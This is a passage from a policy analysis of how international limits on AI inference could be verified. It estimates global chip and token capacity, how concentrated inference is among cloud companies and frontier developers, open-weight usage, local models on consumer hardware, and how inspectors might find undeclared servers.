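Tokens are closer to what users get. In the May study, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world could produce if all its GB200 and GB300 chips served Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model whose serving costs we calculated in the previous section. Companies had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Each GB200 rack would generate 400,000 output tokens per second, for a total of 10.8 billion, and the GB300 racks would bring that to about 20 billion.

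That figure is for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Coding agents often send far more input, such as program files and records of earlier steps. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the same chips running the same model would produce an estimated 6 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000, the estimate falls to 500 million, one-fortieth of the original figure.

The reason is the longer prefill. A 128,000-token prompt is 16 times as long as an 8,000-token one, so passing its tokens through the model's parameters takes 16 times as much work. The model also relates each token to the ones before it, and this work grows with the square of the length, so it increases 256-fold. The reply is still only 1,000 tokens long. Longer prompts also need larger caches, which take longer to read from memory.

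Counting input tokens as well makes most of the range disappear:

| Tokens per request (input + output) | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 + 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 + 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 + 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column follows from Epoch AI's estimates and the length of the requests. It varies less than threefold.

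All these figures depend on generous assumptions, since they include racks that had been sold but were not yet running and treat every rack as serving only the model. Epoch AI's top estimate fell from 36 billion to 20 billion output tokens per second when it adjusted its calculation to match real tests. Even the adjusted figure may be too high. SemiAnalysis' tests imply 72,000 tokens per second per rack. At that rate, all 48,000 racks would produce about 3.5 billion tokens per second, although each user would get faster replies than Epoch AI assumed.

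In another respect the estimates are too low, because they count only these racks, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the rest produced as much per unit of computing power, the top estimate would rise to 50 billion. The increase would probably be smaller, because much of the rest consists of older chips, which perform worse than their arithmetic speed suggests.

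### What a cap on tokens would limit

Suppose a state owned all these racks and agreed to produce no more than one billion output tokens per second. It would reach that cap with 5 per cent of its capacity if it answered short requests. If it ran agents with 128,000-token contexts, it could use every rack at full speed and produce only half of what the cap allowed. The cap would therefore restrict ordinary chatbots far more than the long-running agents that negotiators might worry about most.

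A cap on all tokens, including input, would treat the two cases more evenly, but caching would complicate the count. Agents resend much the same text at every step, and cached tokens take much less computing than new ones. Epoch AI assumed that 80 per cent of software engineers' input tokens came from a cache when it converted their token budgets into output. A verifier would need to know which tokens were cached, or an operator could dispute the count in whichever direction suited it.

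A token cap would also ignore model size. It would count a token from K2.6 the same as one from a model a tenth its size, so an operator near the limit would have a reason to switch to the largest model it could run and get more from each token. The verifier could weight tokens by the operations needed to produce them, but would then need to know the size of the model and the length of every request.

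Other units have the same weakness. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on models that need little compute. The same chips would support fewer agents if the models needed more compute, though each agent might be more capable.

A fixed token cap would also become outdated quickly. Both Google's token traffic and the estimated world total have been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the hardware stock. At that rate, traffic would reach a cap set at twice the current level within four months. Traffic can outgrow hardware because operators use smaller and more efficient models, so a rise in tokens may not mean a similar rise in computing.

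Token traffic is not enough to work out the share of chips that perform inference. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. If eight of every nine are input tokens, that leaves roughly 560 million output tokens per second, which is 3 per cent of what the GB200 and GB300 racks could produce in Epoch AI's calculation for that mix. This low figure does not show that the rest of the world's chips do other work, because much of the traffic may come from older chips or from models larger than K2.6, which produce fewer tokens on the same hardware, and no operator fills every rack all day.

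### What the counts leave out

A world total reveals little about where the chips are. In early 2026, Epoch AI treated location as outside the scope of its work on chip ownership, and its separate map of large data centres covered only a minority of the stock. In November it released a dataset based on chip imports. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures help with a national cap, but they don't give inspectors the addresses of the sites they want to visit.

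Smuggling makes even the national figures less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the whole $3.2 billion gap was spent on chips at $37,500 each, it would have bought about 85,000. Even if each were a recent chip worth two or three H100e, that would be around 1 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. But this is one route, and the gap was visible only because China recorded the imports.

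The world total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it first sold them, but they are attributed to the wrong country or owner. Epoch AI's standard figures for China exclude them, and users of its ownership dataset have to switch on a separate estimate to see them. Smuggling would affect a cap on the world's total stock less than a cap on each state's stock.

A significant minority of the stock belongs to owners that the dataset groups as "Other". They include dozens of neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and national laboratories. The total includes their chips, but an inspector would have to find out who has them. Because the total is based on sales, it also includes chips that have since broken or gone out of use.

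The dataset includes no consumer hardware. Its estimates for Nvidia start from the company's data-centre revenue, which was about 88 per cent of its total in 2024. Gaming graphics cards are part of the remaining 12 per cent. They usually offer more arithmetic per dollar than data-centre chips, so their share of Nvidia's computing power could be well above their share of its revenue. Most laptops and phones use processors from companies outside the dataset, such as Apple, Intel and Qualcomm.

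There is no defensible estimate of the total consumer stock. Researchers would need to know how many devices of each type are still in use, how fast they are, how much memory they have and how long their owners would let them run AI models. Simple assumptions give very different answers. Two billion devices, each with one hundredth of an H100's peak speed, would equal 20 million H100e, as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Half a billion devices, each with one five-hundredth of an H100's peak speed, would equal only one million.

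Neither total would be comparable with the data-centre stock, because most of these devices have far too little memory to run a model like K2.6 by themselves.

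## Whether frontier inference is concentrating or spreading

Models as large as K2.6 run mainly in data centres. If a few companies controlled nearly all of those data centres, inspectors could count most frontier inference by visiting them, and the third premise would be false today. Published figures on concentration seem to conflict only because they measure different things. Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but the five best-equipped AI developers probably use less than half of it, and on some platforms most tokens come from models that anyone can download.

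### Owners, users, locations and models

In 2026 xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. SpaceX owns the chips, but Anthropic decides what they do, and they presumably run its Claude models. A count of computing power by user would therefore move this capacity from xAI to Anthropic, while counts by owner or location would stay the same.

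OpenAI and Anthropic own few AI chips because they rent nearly all their hardware, but they rank first and third among users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (range about 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic used 1.19 million (about 0.8 to 1.7 million). OpenAI's chips belonged mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google.

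Both totals rise if they include every chip that runs the developer's models, regardless of who operates it. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to these models from their own servers, which Epoch AI thinks would add roughly 25 per cent to each developer's total. The developer earns a share of the revenue but, as Epoch AI notes, may have no operational control over the hardware. OpenAI divided its own computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. By those figures, Microsoft ran about a third of the computing that served OpenAI's models, and an inspector who examined only OpenAI's records could miss it.

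A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its chips are. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, whereas about 10 per cent of it is in China according to the import data. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure omits, may explain part of the difference.

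### Evidence for concentration

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates from company statements and analysts' figures that the five accounted for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Their share of total computing power is higher because Google and Amazon also design chips for themselves. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost four million of its five million H100 equivalents.

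Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs from Google in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The purchases would reduce the hyperscalers' share of chip ownership, but this would have little to do with dispersal because Anthropic was already one of the largest users.

Computing use has been growing fastest at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing fourfold a year.

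Epoch AI illustrates what such a gap would do if it lasted. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and quadruple it every year while the world total triples:

share after t years = 20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

If the trend continued, the two companies' share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The trend would also slow, because once the two companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

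Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a more aggressive forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dylan Patel* (2026). He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the computing that comes online in 2026, will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027, and will control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028. New chips do several times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets most of the new chips soon has most of the total computing.

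All these figures combine inference with research and training. Dylan Patel expects the leading developers to spend much of their profit from inference on more training, and the interview describes computing shifting from inference to research. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore end up with most of the world's chips but a considerably smaller share of its inference.

### Evidence for dispersal

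Epoch AI's central estimates for the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division) add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38 per cent of the world's operating chips if new ones took three months to enter service, or 51 per cent if they took six. Epoch AI concludes that the share was probably under half.

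Much of the computing outside the five laboratories was still in very large companies. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use its Gemini models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. This computing is spread over many uses, but an inspector could still find a good deal of it at Google and Meta.

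The ownership figures give a better idea of how much hardware belongs to others. Hyperscalers own 71 per cent, Chinese companies 5 per cent and xAI about 3 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent or so came to roughly four million H100e at the end of 2025.

Neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, probably own the largest part of it. The biggest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. Other large ones include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more. But neoclouds spread out the ownership of chips more than their use, because some of their largest customers are the same few companies. CoreWeave, for example, rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

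Sovereign AI is Nvidia's name for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. They made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of them, so the category overlaps with neoclouds. The remaining owners include research laboratories and businesses that buy their own servers for privacy or control. Some operators use modular data centres, prefabricated units they can install beside a factory or power plant. Epoch AI's ownership data do not separate these from other facilities.

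Computing power outside the five hyperscalers grew about sixfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, even as its share of the world stock fell from 37 to 29 per cent. This was possible because the total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year. Inspectors who could cover only the hyperscalers would have missed about six times as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start.

### The open-weight share of tokens

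Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, so users can choose among hosts. The best evidence of how much people use these models comes from gateways, which let software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports one gateway's traffic up to July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives the August figures.

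| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Kitson puts the April share at 13 per cent, probably because Vercel revises earlier months. A similar change has occurred at OpenRouter, a larger gateway. The investor Tunguz (2025) wrote that open models held a stable 22 to 25 per cent of OpenRouter's market. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put them at 69 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models. In the week to 22 November 2026, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Two models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, came first and second.

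Gateways attract developers who compare prices and switch often, so their customers are a poor sample of all users. Their data leaves out people who type into ChatGPT or see an AI summary above their search results. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026. That is about 740 trillion a week, three and a half times OpenRouter's weekly total six months later.

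Token counts also overstate how much computing open models use, because many open-model tokens come from small, cheap models. In August the average closed-model token on Vercel's gateway cost nearly eight times as much as the average open one. Spending probably understates open models' share of computing, because the leading closed developers charge far more than their computing costs. The open-weight share of computing on the gateway was therefore probably between 14 and 56 per cent.

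More importantly for an inspector, these figures show which models were used, not whose chips they ran on. The hyperscalers' clouds all host both open-weight and closed models. If a customer switches from Claude to DeepSeek on Amazon's cloud, the open-weight share of tokens rises, but the inference still runs on Amazon's hardware.

### What pulls inference together and what pulls it apart

Large operators have lower costs because they can batch many users' requests on big racks. When chips are scarce, the leading developers can also outbid everyone else. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A host that makes only $20 million per megawatt from open models can pay today's price, but it would lose its chips if the leading developers bid $25 million.

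Closed weights have a similar effect, because anyone who wants the best model must go to its developer or a cloud the developer has approved. In July Anthropic received 65 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 per cent of the tokens. Many customers evidently think its models are worth the premium.

The forces dispersing inference are more varied, and several spread it across more locations without adding many operators. Latency, the delay before a reply arrives, is a weak reason to put a chatbot near its users but matters more for voice assistants and robots. Data-residency laws require companies to keep certain data within a country. A hyperscaler can comply by building a data centre there, which gives inspectors another site to visit but no new company. Privacy has a stronger effect when it leads a business to buy its own servers, because the business then becomes a new operator.

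Cheap, capable models reduce the hardware an operator needs, but they do not necessarily take work away from the large providers. In July, 85 per cent of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to a wide range of customers, since some of its largest buyers design rival chips. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as financing neoclouds to create a "multipolar world".

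The case for concentration is strongest if frontier models stay much more valuable than their competitors. Frontier developers could then keep paying more for chips, use them to train still better models, and charge enough for those models to fund the next round. Small hosts would stay in business only by using hardware that the leaders did not want.

One reason to expect inference to spread is that a new host needs little to start. Dylan Patel says that someone can buy a GB300 rack, download the Kimi weights and free serving software, sell the output through OpenRouter and earn more than the computing costs. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, as *The Epoch Brief* reported in June. If models that far behind are good enough for most work, the leading developers cannot charge several times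 as much for long, and they lose the income that lets them outbid everyone else.

The disagreement is largely about how much customers will pay for those four months. So far they have bought more and more tokens from open models but still spend most of their money on closed ones. This fits with inference for the most demanding work becoming more concentrated while inference for routine work spreads.

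### Which measure matters to a verifier

An inspector counting chips needs the cooperation of the company that runs the building, which can open the doors and read the meters. Ownership is the closest available measure of who runs it. The five hyperscalers' 71 per cent share is therefore encouraging for a limit on total computing. Including large neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which is easy to find, would raise the coverage further.

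To enforce a cap per operator, the inspector would need to know who uses the chips. This would require the clouds' customer records, including those for models that a cloud serves on a developer's behalf. Enforcing a ban on certain uses depends on who can see the requests, which could be the developer, the cloud or a customer who has rented bare chips and installed an open model.

None of the shares measures how much inference takes place where nobody could count it, which is the subject of the third premise. Most of today's frontier inference probably runs at companies that an inspector could name, so the premise has little support as a description of the present. But the world stock is so large that small shares matter. If inspectors could not trace a quarter of the four million H100e held by miscellaneous owners, they would miss about one million, nearly as many as Anthropic used for all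 its research and inference at the end of 2025.

### How a limit could change the pattern

Customers can switch models quickly. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40 per cent in April 2026 to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter. Vercel says changing models takes one line of code.

American export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July. Its daily traffic on the gateway soon returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Many earlier users had presumably switched to something else. They may have chosen another Anthropic model in the same data centres, so the episode is evidence that customers change models readily, but only weak evidence about whether inference would leave monitored hardware.

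Chips move more slowly, but a limit could redirect new ones. If a cap applied only to the largest developers, they would have less reason to outbid everyone else, and smaller hosts could buy more. Suppose the world stock triples in a year and the hyperscalers buy only half of the new chips:

new share = (71 per cent × 1 + 50 per cent × 2) ÷ 3 = 57 per cent

The hyperscalers' share would fall by 14 percentage points in one year without anyone moving an existing chip. A limit might also slow chip sales, which would make the change take longer. Hyperscalers could instead keep buying chips and rent the capacity to thousands of smaller customers. Ownership would then stay concentrated while use spread out, which would undermine a cap per operator much more than a cap on total computing.

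Closed models would be the slowest to spread, because a developer running one on scattered servers would have to trust every host with weights that are worth billions of dollars and easy to copy. Open-weight models don't have this obstacle. A limit that covered only the largest providers would therefore probably push routine work and open models onto scattered servers first, and leave the most capable closed models where inspectors could still find them.

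## Open-weight models on private machines and consumer devices

An inspector could trace a company that hosts open models on scattered servers through its customers, invoices and internet traffic. Someone who downloads the weights for personal use leaves much less evidence. Free programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio run a model on the user's own computer without sending data to a cloud company, as *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) describes. This involves no provider, account, token bill or outside log, and the model can run offline once its files are downloaded. The computer purchase, the download and a higher electricity bill may leave records, but these don't show how many tokens the machine produced or what they were for.

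The developer of a closed model can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights, because people can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. An agreement could restrict future releases, but it would do little to restrict models that people had already saved.

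### How large models fit on small machines

Memory is usually the main obstacle. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, more than any gaming graphics card has. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model needs only about 20 GB.

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits makes it somewhat less accurate. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that each step down lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 54.5 per cent at 16 bits and 49 per cent at 4 bits on a test of graduate-level knowledge. At 4 bits it still slightly outscored the 4-billion-parameter version at 16 bits, which takes up about as much memory. Someone with a small machine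 therefore does better with a larger model at low precision than with a smaller one at high precision.

Distillation makes small models more capable by training them on a larger model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, about a twentieth of R1's size. The distilled model scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Alibaba's own 32-billion-parameter model from four months earlier scored 47 per cent.

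Some computers also now have much more usable memory. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card can use only its own memory at full speed. With unified memory, the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that memory on local devices grew from 10–20 GB in 2020 to 128–512 GB with this design. A 128 GB machine can hold gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters.

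The weights cannot fill all of the memory. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB, Epoch AI put the limit at about 40 billion parameters:

22 GB of weights + 7 GB of KV cache + 2 GB of overhead ≈ 31 GB

The cache figure assumes 8,000 tokens of text. Some reasoning models generate 20,000 tokens per response, which would more than double the cache and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

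| Device | Memory | Model it can hold at about 4 bits | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | 4 billion parameters | 8–28 |
| Laptop (Apple M4) | 16 GB | 9 billion | 7–25 |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 40 billion | 25–80 |
| High-memory workstation (Apple M4 Max) | 128 GB | 120 billion, of which 5 billion active | 60–200 |
| Single server (eight H200s) | 1,130 GB | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion active | about 90 |

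SemiAnalysis measured the server's speed for Kimi K2.6 with four users at once. The other speeds are estimates. For each, the upper figure is the device's advertised memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active parameters, and the lower figure is 30 per cent of that, in line with Epoch AI's correction for data-centre chips.

Most people read more slowly than ten tokens per second, so even the phone is fast enough for a short chat, but it is less suitable for long answers. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone took 37 seconds per question with a 4-billion-parameter model, and an M4 Max took 3.5 seconds.

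Workstations are also becoming harder to distinguish from servers. Dell sells a desktop with 748 GB of memory, enough to hold K2.6's 594 GB of files.

### How far gaming cards trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that anyone with an RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models small enough for a gaming card and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the average gap between the lines.

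The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which partly consists of those two tests and so adds little independent evidence. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In July 2025, for example, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, just below the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months earlier.

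Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since human votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. But gaming-card models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject up to October 2026, includes no update of the gaming-card study. The newer evidence is weaker. Neoteric (2026), a blog, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one gaming card, scored 77.2 per cent in April 2026, when Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6. Anthropic had announced the same score as Qwen's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the lag on this test was about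 seven months. Tunguz (2026) wrote that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model running in 12 GB of memory matched Claude Opus 4.1, but supported this with a chart of one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

A forecast from an advocate of local AI implies a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected one RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2, a leading open model released in June 2026, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the closed frontier, so by this forecast a gaming card would reach the frontier of early 2026 only around the end of 2027. The lag may have grown because the best models now do long agentic tasks, which need more memory for context and are harder for small models, but a single forecast is weak evidence that it has. The available estimates all fall between six months and two years.

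### How far the best open models trail the frontier

The four-month lag in the previous section describes open models of any size, many of which need a server. To calculate it, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as matching the closed one if it won at least 5 per cent of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

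The gap averaged 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The true gap may be larger, for two reasons that Epoch AI acknowledges. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing the related Fable 5, and a lag measured between release dates leaves out that time.

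The gap also seems wider on harder tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short cybersecurity exercises. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because AISI had fewer such simulations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model for cyber operations when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

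Cloutier and colleagues argue in SemiAnalysis that open models are catching up faster. They measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each new period of AI development. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, or six months for agents if the comparison starts from GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Closed developers kept improving their models in the meantime, so a shorter lag does not mean that open models are equally close to the current frontier. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work.

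Whether the lag is four months or eight makes little difference to a verifier, because a limit would probably take longer than that to negotiate. By the time it took effect, models as good as those that had worried the negotiators could already be on private servers.

### Attempts to count self-hosted models

Some self-hosted models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama answers requests on a standard network port and requires no password. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, checked that port across the public IPv4 internet almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 open servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last.

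Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses over the year, but this is a poor estimate of the number of machines because a machine that changes its address is counted again. A quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. They also cite an industry scan that reported more than 175,000 open servers, far more than they found on any one day.

Even the daily figure is a poor measure of computing power. The most common model was the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, which takes up only 271 MB. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 of the servers, roughly four in ten. A server may also list a model but rarely use it.

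However, the scan greatly undercounts self-hosted models. It misses machines behind firewalls and home routers, machines that use IPv6 or a different port, and every program other than Ollama. By default, Ollama on an ordinary computer accepts requests only from that computer, so the scan cannot detect the typical private user. Most of the machines it does find were exposed carelessly or deliberately.

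Many of the exposed servers were hosted in the cloud rather than in private homes or offices. About 43 per cent of the addresses had a registered name that gave some clue to their owner. Of these, 57 per cent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 15 per cent to home internet connections. Someone who rents a cloud server to run an open model has no AI provider, but the cloud company still has a customer record and could tell an inspector where the machine is.

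Download counts, like scans, don't measure how many tokens a model processes. They overstate the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same model every time they start a new machine, and many people try a model once and delete it. They also undercount copies, because one person can download a model and install it on a thousand computers or share it through another site.

Figures for open-model traffic come mainly from hosting companies. Fireworks, which serves open models to other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A great deal of open-model inference therefore runs through a provider that an inspector could ask for records.

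### Slow machines and late capabilities

Consumer devices can already do a lot of inference, which supports the view that they defeat any inference limit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested local models on about a million chat and reasoning questions. The best local model of 2023 answered 23 per cent successfully, and the best of 2025 answered 71 per cent. At least one of the more than 20 models tested succeeded on 89 per cent of the questions. If a limit made hosted inference scarce or expensive, users could move much of this work to their own machines, where nobody could count it.

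These percentages are generous estimates of what local models can do. The 89 per cent figure assumes that the user always knows which model will get the question right. For chat, a local model counted as successful if its answer was at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, an open model that was behind the frontier. The main tests also used single questions, whereas much of the demand for frontier models now comes from agents that work through many steps.

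In a smaller test with agents, private hardware was much slower than a server. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, completed 37.5 per cent of a set of computer tasks on an M4 Max and 39.7 per cent on a server with eight H100s, a difference within the margin of error. But the M4 Max took 22 seconds per query, while the server took two.

Private machines are also inefficient because one user rarely has enough requests to fill a batch. Running Qwen3-8B, a data-centre B200 chip handling 64 requests at once produced about 28 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as an M4 Max handling one.

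If eight in nine of Fireworks' tokens are input, as in the requests modelled earlier, it outputs about 4.4 trillion tokens a day. An RTX 5090 that generates 25 to 80 tokens per second for one user at a time would produce 2 to 7 million a day if it ran nonstop. Matching Fireworks' output would take roughly 600,000 to 2 million such cards, and they would run much smaller models than the best ones Fireworks can serve. Batching would reduce the number of cards needed, but only if someone organised them into a service, whose customers and traffic an inspector could look for.

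Private machines therefore get each capability later than the large providers and produce far less output. Time reduces the first disadvantage, because a model that fits on a gaming card next year may match one that needs a server this year. The gap in output narrows much less, because data centres improve too.

A cap on total computing depends mainly on quantity. The total stock of consumer devices is unknown, but they are a poor substitute for data centres because their owners are scattered and mostly leave them idle. Rival states could therefore probably tolerate each other's laptops and gaming cards under such a cap. They could probably also tolerate them under a cap per operator, unless an operator assembled very large numbers of them.

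The effect of a ban on certain uses depends more on model capability than on speed. If a user needs only a few thousand tokens for a forbidden purpose, a gaming card is fast enough, and the ban can at best delay that use until a good enough model fits on the card. How many dangerous uses need so few tokens is a separate question. Stopping developers from training and publishing better small models would lengthen the delay, but that would be a limit on training rather than inference.

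Of the private machines, a single server best combines the two advantages. It can run the leading open models, which are months behind the frontier, while the models a gaming card can run may be a year or more behind. An eight-chip H200 server produces roughly 90 million tokens a day, as calculated earlier. This matches the output of 13 to 45 gaming cards that each serve one user, and it comes from a model 25 times as large. An office could keep such a server in a locked room and run it without an outside provider.

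## Finding inference hardware that nobody has declared

An inspector has to learn that a server in a locked office exists before checking it. A search for undeclared hardware has to begin with evidence available from outside, such as heat, electricity use, purchases or people willing to talk.

### Sixteen chips and a gigawatt campus

Sixteen H100s, enough to serve Kimi K2.6 to several hundred users at once, draw about 11 kilowatts (kW), or 22 kW with a data centre's usual overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the electricity use of a site with 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes. On that basis, the sixteen chips use about as much electricity as 20 homes.

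At the other extreme, Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to have a capacity of one gigawatt and cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It would use as much electricity as 45,000 of the sixteen-chip sites.

The sixteen chips' power use is a much closer match for that of an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 100 kW does not stand out among mid-size commercial customers, of which the United States has millions. The chips need less than a quarter of that load.

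### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling fans.

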